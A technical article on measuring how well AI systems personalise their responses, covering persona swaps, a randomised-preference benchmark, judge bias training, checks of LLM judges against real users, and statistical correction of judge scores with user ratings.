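Checking a judge's accuracy with the wrong user's persona shows whether the judge uses the persona at all. Swapping personas can also correct a system's score. The judge scores the personalised and generic responses with the right persona, then scores both again with other users' personas. In this invented example, the last column averages over several other users.

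| Response | Right persona | Other users' personas |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| Generic | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Gain | 2.0 | 0.7 |

The personalised response leads by 0.7 even under personas it was not written for. This 0.7 can't come from fitting the intended user specifically, so the evaluator subtracts it, reducing the gain from 2.0 to 1.3.

To see which biases this removes, write the score of response r under persona u as

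score(r, u) = fit(r, u) + liking(r) + leniency(u) + matching(r, u)

Here "liking" is the credit a judge adds to a response regardless of the persona, such as for warmth, length or the style of the judge's own model family. "Leniency" is how generously the judge scores all responses under a given persona. It can vary a lot because some personas describe the user's temper. Hong and colleagues give the example of a user who "tends to be critical and dislike-prone". "Matching" is credit for words that the response shares with the persona.

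Subtracting the generic response's score removes leniency, because both responses face the same persona. Subtracting the gain under other personas then removes liking, because the responses haven't changed. What remains is

corrected gain = difference in specific fit + difference in matching

A judge's bias toward long answers cancels out if it is equally strong under every persona. A response still gets credit for being short when the persona wants a short answer, provided that the other personas want something else. This is an advantage over ordinary length control, which would remove both the bias and the credit.

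The formula assumes that the parts can be added together. This assumption fails near the top of the scale, where a response that scores 9.5 can't gain another full point for warmth.

#### Why a random persona makes word matching worse

The corrected gain still includes credit for matching the persona, and a careless choice of comparison persona increases that credit. Suppose A scores 6.0 under both a nurse's and a teacher's persona, while B scores 8.0 under the nurse's and only 5.5 under the teacher's because it opens with "As a nurse". B's gain over A is 2.0 under the nurse's persona and −0.5 under the teacher's. Subtracting the second from the first gives a corrected gain of 2.5, so the correction rewards B's empty opening more than the raw score did.

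The remedy is a near-miss persona, which keeps the words an echoing response would repeat but changes the fact that should alter the advice. For the nurse, that could be another nurse who runs marathons and likes short answers but works day shifts. The scores are again invented.

| Response | Night-shift nurse | Day-shift nurse | Corrected gain over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, generic | 6.0 | 7.0 | – |
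| B, mentions her job and hobby | 8.0 | 9.0 | 0.0 |
| D, daytime sleep plan | 7.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |

B leads A by 2.0 for both nurses, so its corrected gain is 0. D leads A by 1.0 for the night-shift nurse and trails by 5.0 for the day-shift nurse, so its corrected gain is 6.0. This means that D's advice is highly specific to a night worker, not that she would find D six points better than A, so the evaluator should print the ordinary gain next to the corrected one.

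There is good evidence that the choice of substitute matters, although it comes from prediction accuracy rather than judge scores. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) had a model sort news articles into categories using articles from the user's history, then swapped in other histories.

| History the model received | Accuracy | Drop from the user's own history |
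|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% | – |
| A random other user's | 69.2% | 10.1 points |
| A similar user's | 75.8% | 3.6 points |
| Other users' articles, matched in topic and content | 78.4% | 0.9 points |
| None, with a model trained to work without one | 77.1% | 2.3 points |

Most of the ten-point drop from the random swap came from changing the topic, not the user's identity. The articles' category labels alone reproduced 86% of the gap. In a separate test on users the model hadn't trained on, the random swap still lowered the score by 7.9 points, while the user's own history scored only 0.65 points higher than a similar user's, a difference that could easily be zero (95% interval −1.1 to 2.2).

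Deleting the history from a model trained with it lowered the model's score by 4.8 points, about twice its 2.3-point advantage over a model that had never used history. A personalised system with its persona removed may likewise perform worse than a system built to work without one, which would make it a poor source of generic responses.

Close matches aren't always available. *Less Is Personal* (2026) replaces records in a user's profile with similar records from three other users and drops any record without enough good matches, so its results apply only to the records it could match. Anyone who runs near-miss swaps should report the share of users who had a usable match. Creating the near-miss persona by editing one fact avoids this problem, though the edited persona should still be plausible.

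The swap also removes some real benefits to users. If a system drops long introductions because it has learned that nearly all its users dislike them, its responses improve under every persona, and the correction subtracts that improvement as if it were bias. Using three substitute personas also quadruples the number of judgments needed.

### Giving simulated users random preferences

Arbitrary Preference Mapping, a benchmark by Spohn and colleagues, controls for a judge's general style preferences by making users as likely to dislike a style as to like it.

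Each simulated user has a trait that shows in how they write, such as being enthusiastic or anxious. A random table links these traits to preferences about responses, so enthusiastic users may want persuasive answers in one run and answers that avoid persuasion in the next. The personalising system never sees the table, but during training it can try out responses and learn from simulated users' scores what enthusiastic users want in that run. It then has to recognise the trait in a new user's past prompts.

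#### Why an unpersonalised system scores zero

Let a_i be +1 if the user has trait i, −1 if they have its opposite and 0 if neither applies. Let C_ji be the random link between trait i and response style j, and let J_j(y) be the judge's rating of how strongly response y shows style j. The user's preference for style j is the sum of C_ji · a_i over the traits, and the reward adds up the ratings weighted by these preferences:

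r = Σ C_ji · a_i · J_j(y)

The theorem makes two assumptions. Each link has an average of zero, and the links are independent of the user's traits, the prompt and the response. Then

E[r] = Σ E[C_ji · a_i · J_j(y)] = Σ E[C_ji] · E[a_i · J_j(y)] = Σ 0 · E[a_i · J_j(y)] = 0

Only the second equality requires independence. A system that ignores the user's history satisfies this condition because it cannot learn how this run's table treats the user. Its response may still depend on the user's trait. For example, an enthusiastic prompt may draw a livelier answer, but that answer is as likely to displease the user as to please them, so acting on a stereotype does not raise the score on average.

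No assumption about the judge appears anywhere, so its ratings can be biased in any direction.

Spohn and colleagues also prove that two unpersonalised systems each win 50% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win, if every set of preferences is as likely as its exact opposite. An average preference of zero doesn't guarantee this. If a quarter of users liked a style with strength 3 and the rest disliked it with strength 1, the average would be zero, but the response with more of that style would win only 25% of the time.

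#### The coin-flip version and its check

A simpler form shows the same principle. The judge scores a response from 1 to 10 on some style, and a coin flip decides whether the evaluator keeps the score s or replaces it with 11 − s. The expected result is

(s + 11 − s) / 2 = 5.5

whatever s was. Spohn and colleagues applied this to the four sets of responses that had received such different holistic scores. With ten styles and 100 prompts, the averages were 5.52 for the large model's ordinary responses, 5.42 when it pretended to know the user, 5.48 for the warm style and 5.40 for the small model.

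The check confirms that the procedure works as intended, but it was almost certain to pass. If scores typically lie two or three points from the middle of the scale, 1,000 coin flips would almost always leave an average within about 0.2 of 5.5. Random numbers in place of the judge's scores would also have passed, so the result does not show whether the judge can recognise a persuasive or gentle response.

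Spohn and colleagues test a judge's consistency by asking it to rate how well a response follows a style, then how well it avoids the same style. On a ten-point scale the two ratings should add up to about 11, and across many responses one should fall as the other rises. A judge that gives a response 8 for being elaborate and 7 for avoiding elaboration is off by 4. The theorem still holds for such a judge, but noise in the judge's ratings could hide the difference between a good personalising system and a bad one. Spohn and colleagues chose gpt-oss-120b because it did well on both tests and ran faster than the comparable alternatives. The test needs no human ratings, so it is a cheap way to screen judges for any rubric that includes style.

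#### What the benchmark found

The main results for Qwen-3.5-27B compare each system's responses with non-personalised ones. The win rates exclude ties, so they depend only on the ratio of wins to losses.

| System | Wins per loss | Win rate | Mean gain in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 1.04 | 51% | +0.02 |
| Summaries of similar users' preferences | 1.16 | 54% | +0.26 |
| Routing | 1.79 | 64% | +1.11 |
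| Routing, given the true preference | 2.88 | 74% | +1.93 |

Routing trains a small classifier to predict the user's strongest style preference from past prompts, then adds a matching instruction, such as "be persuasive", to the model's prompt. The oracle version, which receives the true preference, shows how well such instructions could work with a perfect classifier. Even then, the generic response wins a quarter of the decided comparisons. Some prompts, such as short factual questions, allow little variation in style, and a generic answer will sometimes match a random preference by chance.

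The unpersonalised system came out close to 1 win per loss, as the theory predicts. Routing also improved with more evidence about the user, from 1.52 wins per loss with one past conversation to 2.21 with four. This increase is more persuasive than the 1.79 alone, because a score inflated by general polish should not rise with the length of the history.

#### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem covers only unpersonalised systems. Suppose a personalising system's responses deserve a persuasiveness rating of 8 for users who like persuasive text and 2 for users who don't. The second rating is subtracted, so the average reward is (8 − 2)/2 = 3. If a judge adds 2 points to every rating, the reward is still (10 − 4)/2 = 3. If it adds 2 points only to strongly persuasive text, the reward rises to (10 − 2)/2 = 4. A personalised system's score can therefore be too high or too low even though the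 zero point is right. In this benchmark, gpt-oss-120b supplied the scores for both training and testing, so routing may partly have learned that model's standard for persuasiveness.

The benchmark's users are synthetic, and their preferences are deliberately arbitrary. If anxious people do tend to want gentle answers, a system that used this pattern would serve them better from the first message but would earn no credit for it on the benchmark. Spohn and colleagues accept this so that systems can't earn credit for personalisation by applying stereotypes.

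The method also works only for preferences that can be assigned at random. An evaluator can flip a coin to decide whether a simulated user likes elaborate answers, but not whether a night worker needs to sleep by day. The method suits tests of tone, length and format, but it can't distinguish D's advice from A's.

### Training a judge on cases that expose its biases

The remaining option is to change the judge. Zhou and colleagues first sorted 12 biases into four groups.

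| Group | Irrelevant cues that sway the judge |
|---|---|
| Superficial quality | length, citations, attractive formatting, confident wording, flattery or agreement, emotional tone, specific-looking details |
| Context | a claim that most people prefer one response; a phrase that makes the second response look like a considered revision |
| Presentation | the order of the responses |
| Diversity | statements of the writer's gender or race |

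Family preference and attribute mentions aren't on the list, and the judges in this work saw no persona.

Zhou and colleagues measured each bias using pairs of responses in which people had preferred one. They usually added the cue to the worse response. For surface features such as confident wording, a model also rewrote the better response to weaken the feature. The bias score is the share of the judge's correct verdicts that the cue overturns. Two annotators checked 100 of the rewritten pairs and found the better response still better in 97.

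The scores for untrained judges ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus, a model fine-tuned for judging. Specialised training evidently doesn't protect a judge if the training data contain no cases of this kind.

Zhou and colleagues then built such data. For most of the biases, they had GPT-4o write additional bad responses that contained subtle errors but displayed the cue prominently. They trained a generative judge, which writes out its verdict, first on examples of GPT-4o's reasoning and then by rewarding each correct verdict. They also trained a reward model to rank the good response above all the bad ones at once.

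| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% |
| Same judge, trained without bias cases | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% |
| Same judge, trained with bias cases | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B reward model, ordinary training | 31.2% | 79.8% | 60.0% |
| Same reward model, trained with bias cases | 9.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% |

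Training with the bias cases roughly halved the generative judge's sensitivity to bias compared with the same training without them, but lowered its scores on four general tests of judging by 0.7 to 3.7 points. One bias case for every four ordinary pairs worked best. With equal numbers of each, the judge was no more robust, and its agreement on one of the general tests fell from 60.7% to 53.2%.

The last column shows that, after the training, both judges were more accurate with the misleading cue than without it, by about 5 and 6 points. A judge that had learned to ignore the cue should do equally well on both. In 10 of the 12 tests the cue always favours the worse response, so the judges may have learned to treat confident wording or attractive formatting as a sign of a bad answer. Or the rewriting may have made the worse responses easier to spot. The bias score can't distinguish these explanations,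 because it counts only correct verdicts that become wrong. Adding the same cue to the better response would distinguish them.

Training a judge of persona fit requires examples where warmth and mentions of the persona improve a response and examples where they don't, because warmth suits some users and some mentions explain the advice. The training set should therefore include pairs in which the response with the worse advice contains an empty mention, pairs in which a mention explains the better advice, and pairs that repeat the same two responses for personas that want opposite tones. Nobody appears to have published results for such a training set.

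Training also requires a model whose weights the team can change. Using a stronger judge may be easier. Without this training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about as robust as the 7-billion-parameter judge was with it, and considerably more accurate.

### Choosing between the methods

For advice like the nurse's, the best starting point is a rubric based on needs, applied by a judge that can't see the persona. A near-miss swap on a few hundred questions, scored by a judge that can see the persona, can then show whether the advice depends on the user. Randomised preferences are the better test for a system that adapts only its style. Extra training makes most sense for teams that need a small, cheap judge or a reward model.

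| Bias | Rubric | Persona swap | Randomised preferences | Training on bias cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute mentions | Removed if the criteria test the advice and the judge can't see the persona; kept if they copy the persona | Removed only with near-miss personas; random ones can make it worse | Cancels for unpersonalised systems, but the method can't test advice | Untested |
| Warmth, flattery and feigned familiarity | Reduced, unless a criterion is vague | Cancels if the judge likes them equally under every persona | Cancels for unpersonalised systems | Flattery and emotional tone reduced, with a risk of overcorrection |
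| Length | Reduced if length has its own criterion | Cancels if equal under every persona; credit for a user's own preference remains | Cancels for unpersonalised systems | Reduced, with a risk of overcorrection |
| Family preference | Remains, but smaller on criteria that are easy to verify | Cancels if equal under every persona | Cancels for unpersonalised systems | Untested |

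## Checking the judge against the users it stands in for

Evaluators need to compare a judge's verdicts with people's, whichever scoring method they choose. Published comparisons report very different results. In one 2026 study, a judge agreed with people more than 95% of the time, while in another, four judges did no better than a constant guess. Much of this difference arises because the studies asked people different questions. For the nurse's sleep plan, D, an evaluator could ask any of three questions.

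- Does the response meet a written criterion? Anyone can check whether D gives a latest time for coffee.
- Does the response suit the persona? An outsider reads the nurse's description and gives a third-person rating.
- Does the user like the response? Only the nurse can give this first-person rating.

A judge can be excellent at checking for a coffee time and still have no idea whether she would like the plan.

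### Agreement on written criteria

In *iPrefBench*, Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a phone for its owner, an invented persona with 3,051 recorded events in 26 apps. Each of the 130 tasks leaves out details, as in "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The researchers decided the right restaurant, time and party size in advance and wrote criteria for them. Claude Sonnet 5 then marked each criterion as pass or fail, using the agent's actions and screenshots.

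Two annotators each checked a different 50 of 100 sampled runs. The judge agreed with them on 95.7% of criteria (kappa 0.89) and on whether the whole task succeeded in 97.0% of runs. With about five criteria per task, the judge and the annotators disagreed on roughly 20 of 500 criteria. Since no run had two annotators, we don't know how often people would have agreed with each other.

The judge also saw the owner's full profile and details that the agent could learn only by asking, such as the party size, so it mostly had to compare the agent's work with known answers. In 58.5% of tasks, at least one required detail was missing from the owner's history. A judge in an ordinary persona evaluation would have to guess such details.

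The result is good evidence that a judge can apply a needs-based rubric. It doesn't show that the rubric contains the right needs, and the phone owner isn't a real person who could be asked. An evaluator with real users can show each user the rubric for their persona and ask which criteria they would remove or add.

### Agreement with outsiders

Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026), in *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*, collected third-person ratings using questions from URS Bench, a 2024 collection of real users' requests, and added user profiles to the judge's prompt. They built the profiles from posts on the social network Bluesky, so the questions and the profiles apparently came from different people.

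Nine computer science graduate students compared pairs of responses and chose the one more personalised and useful for the profile. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, matched their majority vote 90.14% of the time, with a kappa of 0.80. The students gave 419 judgments, but no whole number of matches out of 419 gives 90.14%, so 419 is probably the number of individual votes, not comparisons. If three students judged each pair, there were about 140 comparisons, and the margin of error is about 5 percentage points.

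Some comparisons may also have been easy, which would raise agreement. The responses came from two small models before and after fine-tuning, and the judge's average score for one of them rose from 5.59 to 7.27 with the researchers' profiles. The students and the judge had the same profile and instruction to look for personalisation, so both could have rewarded an empty mention of the user's job.

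An appendix to the same paper tests models against real users' choices, and the results are much weaker. The models predicted which responses PRISM participants had preferred. After fine-tuning on the Bluesky profiles, the best model, Qwen3 8B, reached an F1 score of 0.721, compared with 0.707 with no fine-tuning and no profile. These were small models and not the judge, so their results are only loosely comparable with the 90.14%.

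#### The vibe-testing study

In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues studied "vibe-testing", in which people try models on their own tasks and judge the answers by their own standards. To automate this, they wrote personas for four levels of coding experience. A model rewrote standard coding questions to suit each persona, and LLM judges compared the answers on the persona's behalf. Rewriting the questions often changed which model the judges preferred. For the beginner persona, GPT-5.1's win rate against the smaller GPT-OSS-20B rose from 3% to 77%.

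Six graduate students then judged a sample of the comparisons. They agreed with the LLM judges 89.5% of the time on the original questions but only 50.0% of the time on the personalised ones, with a kappa of −0.06. The human check therefore supports the LLM judges on the original questions but not on the personalised ones, which produced the paper's main result.

The personalised sample was very small. The paper says that 8 of the 32 comparisons used personalised questions, although the counts in its results table imply 10. The students agreed on only 40.0% of personalised comparisons, and much of that figure may come from a single item. All six students judged the same two items. If one was personalised, which would fit the published counts, it supplied 15 of the 24 student pairs used to calculate that agreement rate.

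Itzhak and colleagues call the personalised result inconclusive. The rewritten questions produced longer answers, and some students admitted to skimming them. Students also found it hard to judge answers on behalf of a persona whose technical preferences they didn't share or understand. More raters like these would reduce the noise, but they would still be guessing what someone else wants.

### Why agreement between judges doesn't validate them

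The three LLM judges in the vibe-testing study agreed with each other on every personalised comparison. However, Itzhak and colleagues had removed items on which the judges didn't sufficiently agree, so the agreement is less impressive. Still, a similar pattern appears in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), where people and two recent models compared research ideas.

| Comparisons | Judges with each other | People with judges | People with each other |
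|---|---|---|---|
| Coding answers, original questions | 90.9% | 89.5% | 94.4% |
| Coding answers, personalised questions | 100% | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| Research ideas | 82.0% | 64–65% | 44.0% |

Most of the disagreement about the research ideas involved ties. People and judges picked opposite winners in only 7–10% of cases, so the judges' greater similarity to each other was mainly in when they declared a tie.

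Two judges can agree because both are right or because both make the same mistake. Suppose they choose between two responses, without ties, and agree on 82% of comparisons. They could be right on all of these or wrong on all of them, and exactly one judge is right on each of the other 18%, so their average accuracy could be anywhere from 9% to 91%. If they were equally accurate, better than chance, and made independent errors, 82% agreement would imply 90% accuracy (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), but their errors aren't independent if both reward the word "nurse".

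Disagreement is more informative. If two judges differ on 30% of comparisons, their average accuracy can't exceed 85%.

A second judge is still useful for checking that a result doesn't depend on one model. Two research teams ran this check without involving any users. In *iPrefBench*, Gemini 3.7 Flash agreed with the main judge on 95.9% of criteria. Li, Zhong and Kamalloo found that a second judge ranked their models almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.945, though it differed in severity by about a point.

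### Researchers judging reports written for them

The fullest first-person study of this kind is *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, by Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026). They built MyScholarQA, which answers questions by searching scientific papers and writing a report with citations. It first infers a profile from papers the user selects, then proposes actions, such as adding a section on metrics, and writes a report that follows the actions the user approves.

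The researchers began with the usual method of simulated users and an LLM judge. The judge chose personalised actions over generic ones in 91–95% of comparisons, and one researcher, rating a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts, agreed with it 93.3% of the time. But when five real users tried an early version, they approved about 60% of both the personalised and the generic actions. The pilot was very small, and users rated actions individually, whereas the judge chose between lists. All five users did prefer the final personalised report to a generic one.

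The main study involved 21 computer science researchers, hired through the freelance site Upwork for 90-minute interviews. Nineteen already used OpenAI's deep research tool. Each brought five papers that reflected their interests and three questions they wanted answered. They reviewed each statement in their profile, each proposed action, and how well the report carried out the actions they had chosen. They made 1,044 judgments and were satisfied in 73% of them.

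One of the researchers sorted the complaints by cause. The most common complaint about profiles was that they used terms or details that didn't fit the user's field (28% of profile complaints). The most common complaint about actions was that they were too narrow (44%), and the most common about reports was that they were too vague (38%). Some complaints would be nearly impossible to predict from a persona. For example, users objected to statements that were true of their papers but unimportant to them, and rejected actions because they doubted the system could carry them out.

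#### Could a judge have predicted the complaints?

Balepur and colleagues then gave four LLM judges the same context the users had, including the users' papers, the actions and the highlighted passages of the report. The judges also received a definition of the problem to look for and six examples. For each of the nine most common problems, the judges predicted whether the user was satisfied with an output. No judge did significantly better than always guessing the more common answer. Changing the number of examples or removing the definitions didn't help.

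To make the test hard, for every output a user disliked, the researchers added two that the same user liked. One was chosen at random, and the other was as similar as possible in style to the disliked output. A judge therefore couldn't succeed just by learning which users were harsh or which style people disliked. This strengthens the design, but it also gave the judges more near-identical cases than an ordinary evaluation would. Reporting accuracy separately for the random and the similar outputs would show how much this mattered.

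Having two liked outputs for each disliked one also means that always predicting "satisfied" is right 67% of the time. A judge that correctly identifies 70% of liked outputs and 70% of disliked ones is informative about users, but its accuracy is only 70%, three points above that baseline. Reporting the two rates separately would be fairer than reporting accuracy alone.

The samples were small too. The published percentages imply 18 to 43 complaints per problem, or 54 to 129 test cases after adding the liked outputs. With the paper's correction for multiple tests, a judge would have needed roughly 85% accuracy on the smallest set, and nearly 80% on the largest, to do statistically significantly better than the baseline. The study is good evidence that the judges weren't highly accurate, but it can't rule out that they were modestly better than the baseline.

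On larger sets of users' own choices, the judge in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* was only a few points better than a constant guess, and most of the accuracy that Dong and colleagues found on chatbot responses remained without the persona.

First-person ratings also have limits. The participants in the MyScholarQA study could see highlights marking where the system had personalised the report, which may have influenced their ratings. They also rated reports on first reading, before they could know whether the reports would help their research. Balepur and colleagues suggest longer studies that measure outcomes such as time taken and citations opened.

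Few researchers collect ratings from real users. In a survey of 31 personalisation papers from the 2025 ACL conference, 17 or 18 used LLM judges (the survey gives both figures), 10 checked the judge's reliability, and only two ran a study with real end users.

### Predicting one person's verdicts

If a description gives a judge too little information about a user, the user's past decisions might provide more. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He et al., SIGDIAL 2026) collected 4,200 judgments from 32 trained annotators, who compared chatbot responses for helpfulness or harmlessness and could choose either response or neither. The annotators then watched a replay of their activity and explained their decisions aloud.

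For each annotator and task, the researchers set aside 40 judgments as possible examples for the judge and tested it on 60 others. They varied the model, the number of examples and the information in each example. The table gives average accuracy.

| What the judge saw | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| The person's verdicts | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Verdicts and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
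| Verdicts and a log of clicks and reading time | 45.7% | 49.2% |

The reasons helped, while the activity logs made predictions worse. Accuracy stopped improving much after four examples. The best of the recommended settings used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and their reasons. It reached 58.1% accuracy on harmlessness, 9.9 points above the same model without examples, and 55.8% on helpfulness, a gain of 5.8 points. The researchers picked this setting after comparing many, so the gains would probably be smaller on new data.

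The paper also examines cases where an annotator disagreed with the majority. The judges with personal examples got 36–37% of these right. Always predicting the majority view would get none right, but random guessing among three options would get 33%, so the result is limited evidence that the judges can predict individual views.

Accuracy on helpfulness ranged from 38.6% for the annotator who was hardest to predict to 65.5% for the easiest. Accuracy was much lower for people who often chose neither response (a correlation of −0.89) and for those who often disagreed with others. A judge may therefore work best for people with common tastes, and an overall average would not show this.

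The annotators judged responses to other people's conversations, so these weren't ratings by the intended users. The method could still be applied to users, and asking them to explain about four past choices seems an easy way to improve a persona. This use would need its own test against new choices by the same users.

### How consistent users are

Even a perfect judge can't match every choice if users sometimes change their minds. He and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't ask annotators to repeat judgments, so the highest achievable accuracy in their study is unknown.

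*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives a rough estimate of how consistent users' preferences are. When ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons, their preferences held 68.0% of the time, with strong preferences holding more often (73.9%) than slight ones (58.6%).

It would be natural to treat 68% as the maximum for a judge, but the true maximum may be higher. Two answers from the same person both contain noise, while a perfect judge would predict the person's stable preference without any. Suppose that a user picks the response they really prefer with probability q each time, independently. Their two answers then match with probability

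q² + (1 − q)²

This equals 0.68 when q is 0.80. If q is the same for every pair, a perfect judge would match 80% of recorded choices. If some preferences are stable and the rest are coin flips, it would match 68%. Under this model, a judge's highest possible match rate lies between those two figures. For strong preferences, the range is 74% to 85%.

The study's LLM judge reached 59.6% accuracy on strong preferences, where a constant guess scored 55.0%. This gain is only about 15–24% of the possible improvement over guessing, so users' inconsistency doesn't explain most of the judge's failure. The statistical model trained on users' choices reached 72.8%, close to the low end of the estimated range for the best possible score. That range is rough because it comes from only 46 repeated choices by ten people.

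People may be more consistent when they describe responses than when they say which they prefer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, and no repeat rating moved by more than one point. These ratings aren't directly comparable with preference ratings, since a one-point move on a preference scale can turn a slight preference into a tie.

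### A validation protocol

The following steps combine the best parts of these studies.

1. Recruit people who use the system or plausibly would, and have them bring their own questions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT accounts to produce an editable profile and a list of recent questions, so the researchers never received their full conversations. The judge should see the same kind of persona that it will see in the real evaluation. If participants correct their profiles, running the judge on both versions will show how much the errors matter.

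2. Have the same model write the personalised and generic response to each question, and include every system that the judge will later compare. Under the same instructions, users preferred personalised answers from Claude Opus 5 by 48.1% to 36.5%, but preferred generic answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro by 59.5% to 30.7%. Choose at least some pairs at random, since a sample of only the most different pairs won't represent ordinary use.

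3. Hide which response is personalised. Remove labels and highlights, randomise the sides, and ask which answer the user would rather receive. A response that begins "As a nurse" will still give itself away. After recording each choice, ask the user to guess which response was personalised, so that you can compare results for correct and incorrect guesses.

4. Offer a few broad options, including a tie, and ask for a short reason. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* found that experts disagreed substantially on fine-grained scores but agreed more on broader selections. The reasons can become examples for the judge, as long as they come from questions outside the test.

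5. Run the judge in both orders, with and without the persona. Settle the prompt and any certainty threshold on one group of users and test them on another.

6. Ask every user to repeat a few comparisons several days later, with the responses in the opposite order. With 40 users and three repeats each, the margin of error on their consistency is about 8 percentage points, or somewhat more if some users are much less consistent than others.

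7. Report the judge's agreement with each user, then average over users. Set each figure beside the agreement from always predicting that user's most common choice. Report kappa and the treatment of ties as well.

Suppose that 24 of the 40 users usually want personalised answers and 16 usually don't. If the judge agrees with the first group 76% of the time and the second group 44% of the time, the average is 63%. You couldn't tell from that average that the judge is worse than a coin flip for two fifths of users.

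With 15 comparisons per user, the margin of error for one person's figure is around 24 percentage points, so a low figure doesn't prove that the judge fails that person. It is safer to look at groups that the evaluator defined in advance, such as people who asked for short answers.

The overall margin of error should also account for the number of users. If answers by the same person are alike, 15 answers from one person tell you less than one answer from each of 15 people. The usual adjustment divides the number of comparisons by

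1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of comparisons per user and ρ is the correlation between a judge's successes on the same user. With m = 15 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 2.4, so 600 comparisons are worth only 250 independent ones. The margin of error then grows from about 4 to 6 percentage points, and recruiting more users will reduce it faster than asking the same 40 people more questions.

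## Correcting and reporting the score with a sample of user ratings

The user ratings that test a judge can also correct its score. In an invented example, a judge compares a system's personalised responses with its generic ones on 2,000 questions and picks the personalised response 68% of the time, with a margin of error of 2 percentage points. For another 200 comparisons, randomly sampled from the same pool, the evaluator has both the judge's verdict and the user's own choice.

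| | User chose personalised | User chose generic |
|---|---|---|
| Judge chose personalised | 95 | 45 |
| Judge chose generic | 15 | 45 |

The judge picked the personalised response in 70% of these 200 comparisons, and the users picked it in 55%. They agreed in 140 (70%), which is realistic for a recent judge. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched 68.34% of about 55,000 human votes on chatbot responses. In the example's other 60 comparisons, the judge wrongly favoured the personalised response 45 times and the generic one 15 times, so it overstated the personalised response's win rate by 15 points.

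The evaluator could ignore the judge and report the users' 55%. With 200 ratings, the margin of error is 6.9 points, so the true win rate could be anywhere from 48% to 62%. The judge's other 2,000 verdicts might narrow that range, if the evaluator can use them without bringing in the judge's bias.

### Subtracting the judge's average error

Prediction-powered inference does this. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientific problems where a model's predictions are plentiful and real measurements are scarce. For an average, the method takes the mean prediction on the large set and subtracts the mean error on the small one:

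plain estimate = J_large − (J_sample − U_sample)

J_large is the judge's win rate on the 2,000 comparisons, J_sample is its win rate on the 200, and U_sample is the users' win rate on the 200. The corrected win rate is 68 − (70 − 55) = 53%.

Both sets contribute uncertainty, so the variance has two terms:

variance = Var(J − U)/n + Var(J)/N

Here n is 200 and N is 2,000. J is 1 when the judge picks the personalised response and 0 when it doesn't, and U is the same for the user. J − U is therefore the judge's error on one comparison. It is +1 in 45 cases, −1 in 15 and 0 in the rest, which gives a variance of 0.2775. The variance of the judge's verdicts on the large set is 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.2176. The margin of error is

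1.96 × √(0.2775/200 + 0.2176/2,000) = 0.076

or 7.6 points. This is wider than the 6.9 points from the user ratings alone. The judge's errors vary more between comparisons (0.2775) than the users' choices do (0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475), so 200 ratings measure the average error less precisely than they measure the win rate itself. The plain correction removed the bias, but the evaluator would have done better without the judge.

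### Choosing how much weight to give the judge

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the judge a weight, w:

tuned estimate = U_sample + w · (J_large − J_sample)

variance = Var(U − wJ)/n + w² · Var(J)/N

A weight of 1 gives the plain correction, and a weight of 0 leaves only the user ratings. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the judge is biased. The judge overstates the win rate by the same amount in both sets on average, so the bias cancels when we subtract J_sample from J_large. The weight affects only the precision, and the best one is

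w = Cov(U, J) / ((1 + n/N) · Var(J))

The covariance measures how much more often the judge and the user both pick the personalised response than if their choices were unrelated. It is 0.475 − 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.09. The variance of the judge's verdicts on the sample is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. The weight is therefore 0.09 / (1.1 × 0.21) = 0.39. The tuned estimate is 55 + 0.39 × (68 − 70) = 54.2%, with a margin of error of 6.4 points.

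The same formulas work for scores on a ten-point scale if J and U are the differences in score between the personalised and the generic response.

The cancellation depends on random sampling. If only the most enthusiastic users give ratings, the corrected figure describes only them. A partial check is to compare the judge's win rates on the two sets. Chance could easily produce a difference of 2 points here, but a difference of 10 would suggest the sample isn't representative.

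### What the judge's verdicts are worth

The tuned correction narrowed the margin of error by only half a point. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the number of user ratings that would be equally precise without a judge:

equivalent ratings = n / (1 − r² · (1 − n/total))

Here r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the users' choices, and the total is 2,200 comparisons. In the example r² is 0.16, and the formula gives 233. The 2,000 extra verdicts are equivalent to about 33 user ratings. Even an unlimited number of verdicts would be equivalent to only 37, because the judge's choices follow the users' only weakly.

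In simulations, Arawjo found that a judge becomes clearly useful at an r² of about 0.4 and isn't worth using below about 0.2. At 0.4, the 200 ratings in the example would be as informative as 314 ratings without the judge. If the judge and the users both chose the personalised response 55% of the time, they would have to agree on about 82% of comparisons to reach an r² of 0.4. Persona judges have mostly agreed with users much less often than that, so for now collecting more ratings is usually a better way to narrow the interval.

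The corrected interval runs from 47.8% to 60.6%, so it includes 50%, the value that would mean no gain. The judge's scores alone had seemed to prove a large gain. If the estimate stayed at 54.2%, the evaluator would need about 470 user ratings to rule out 50%.

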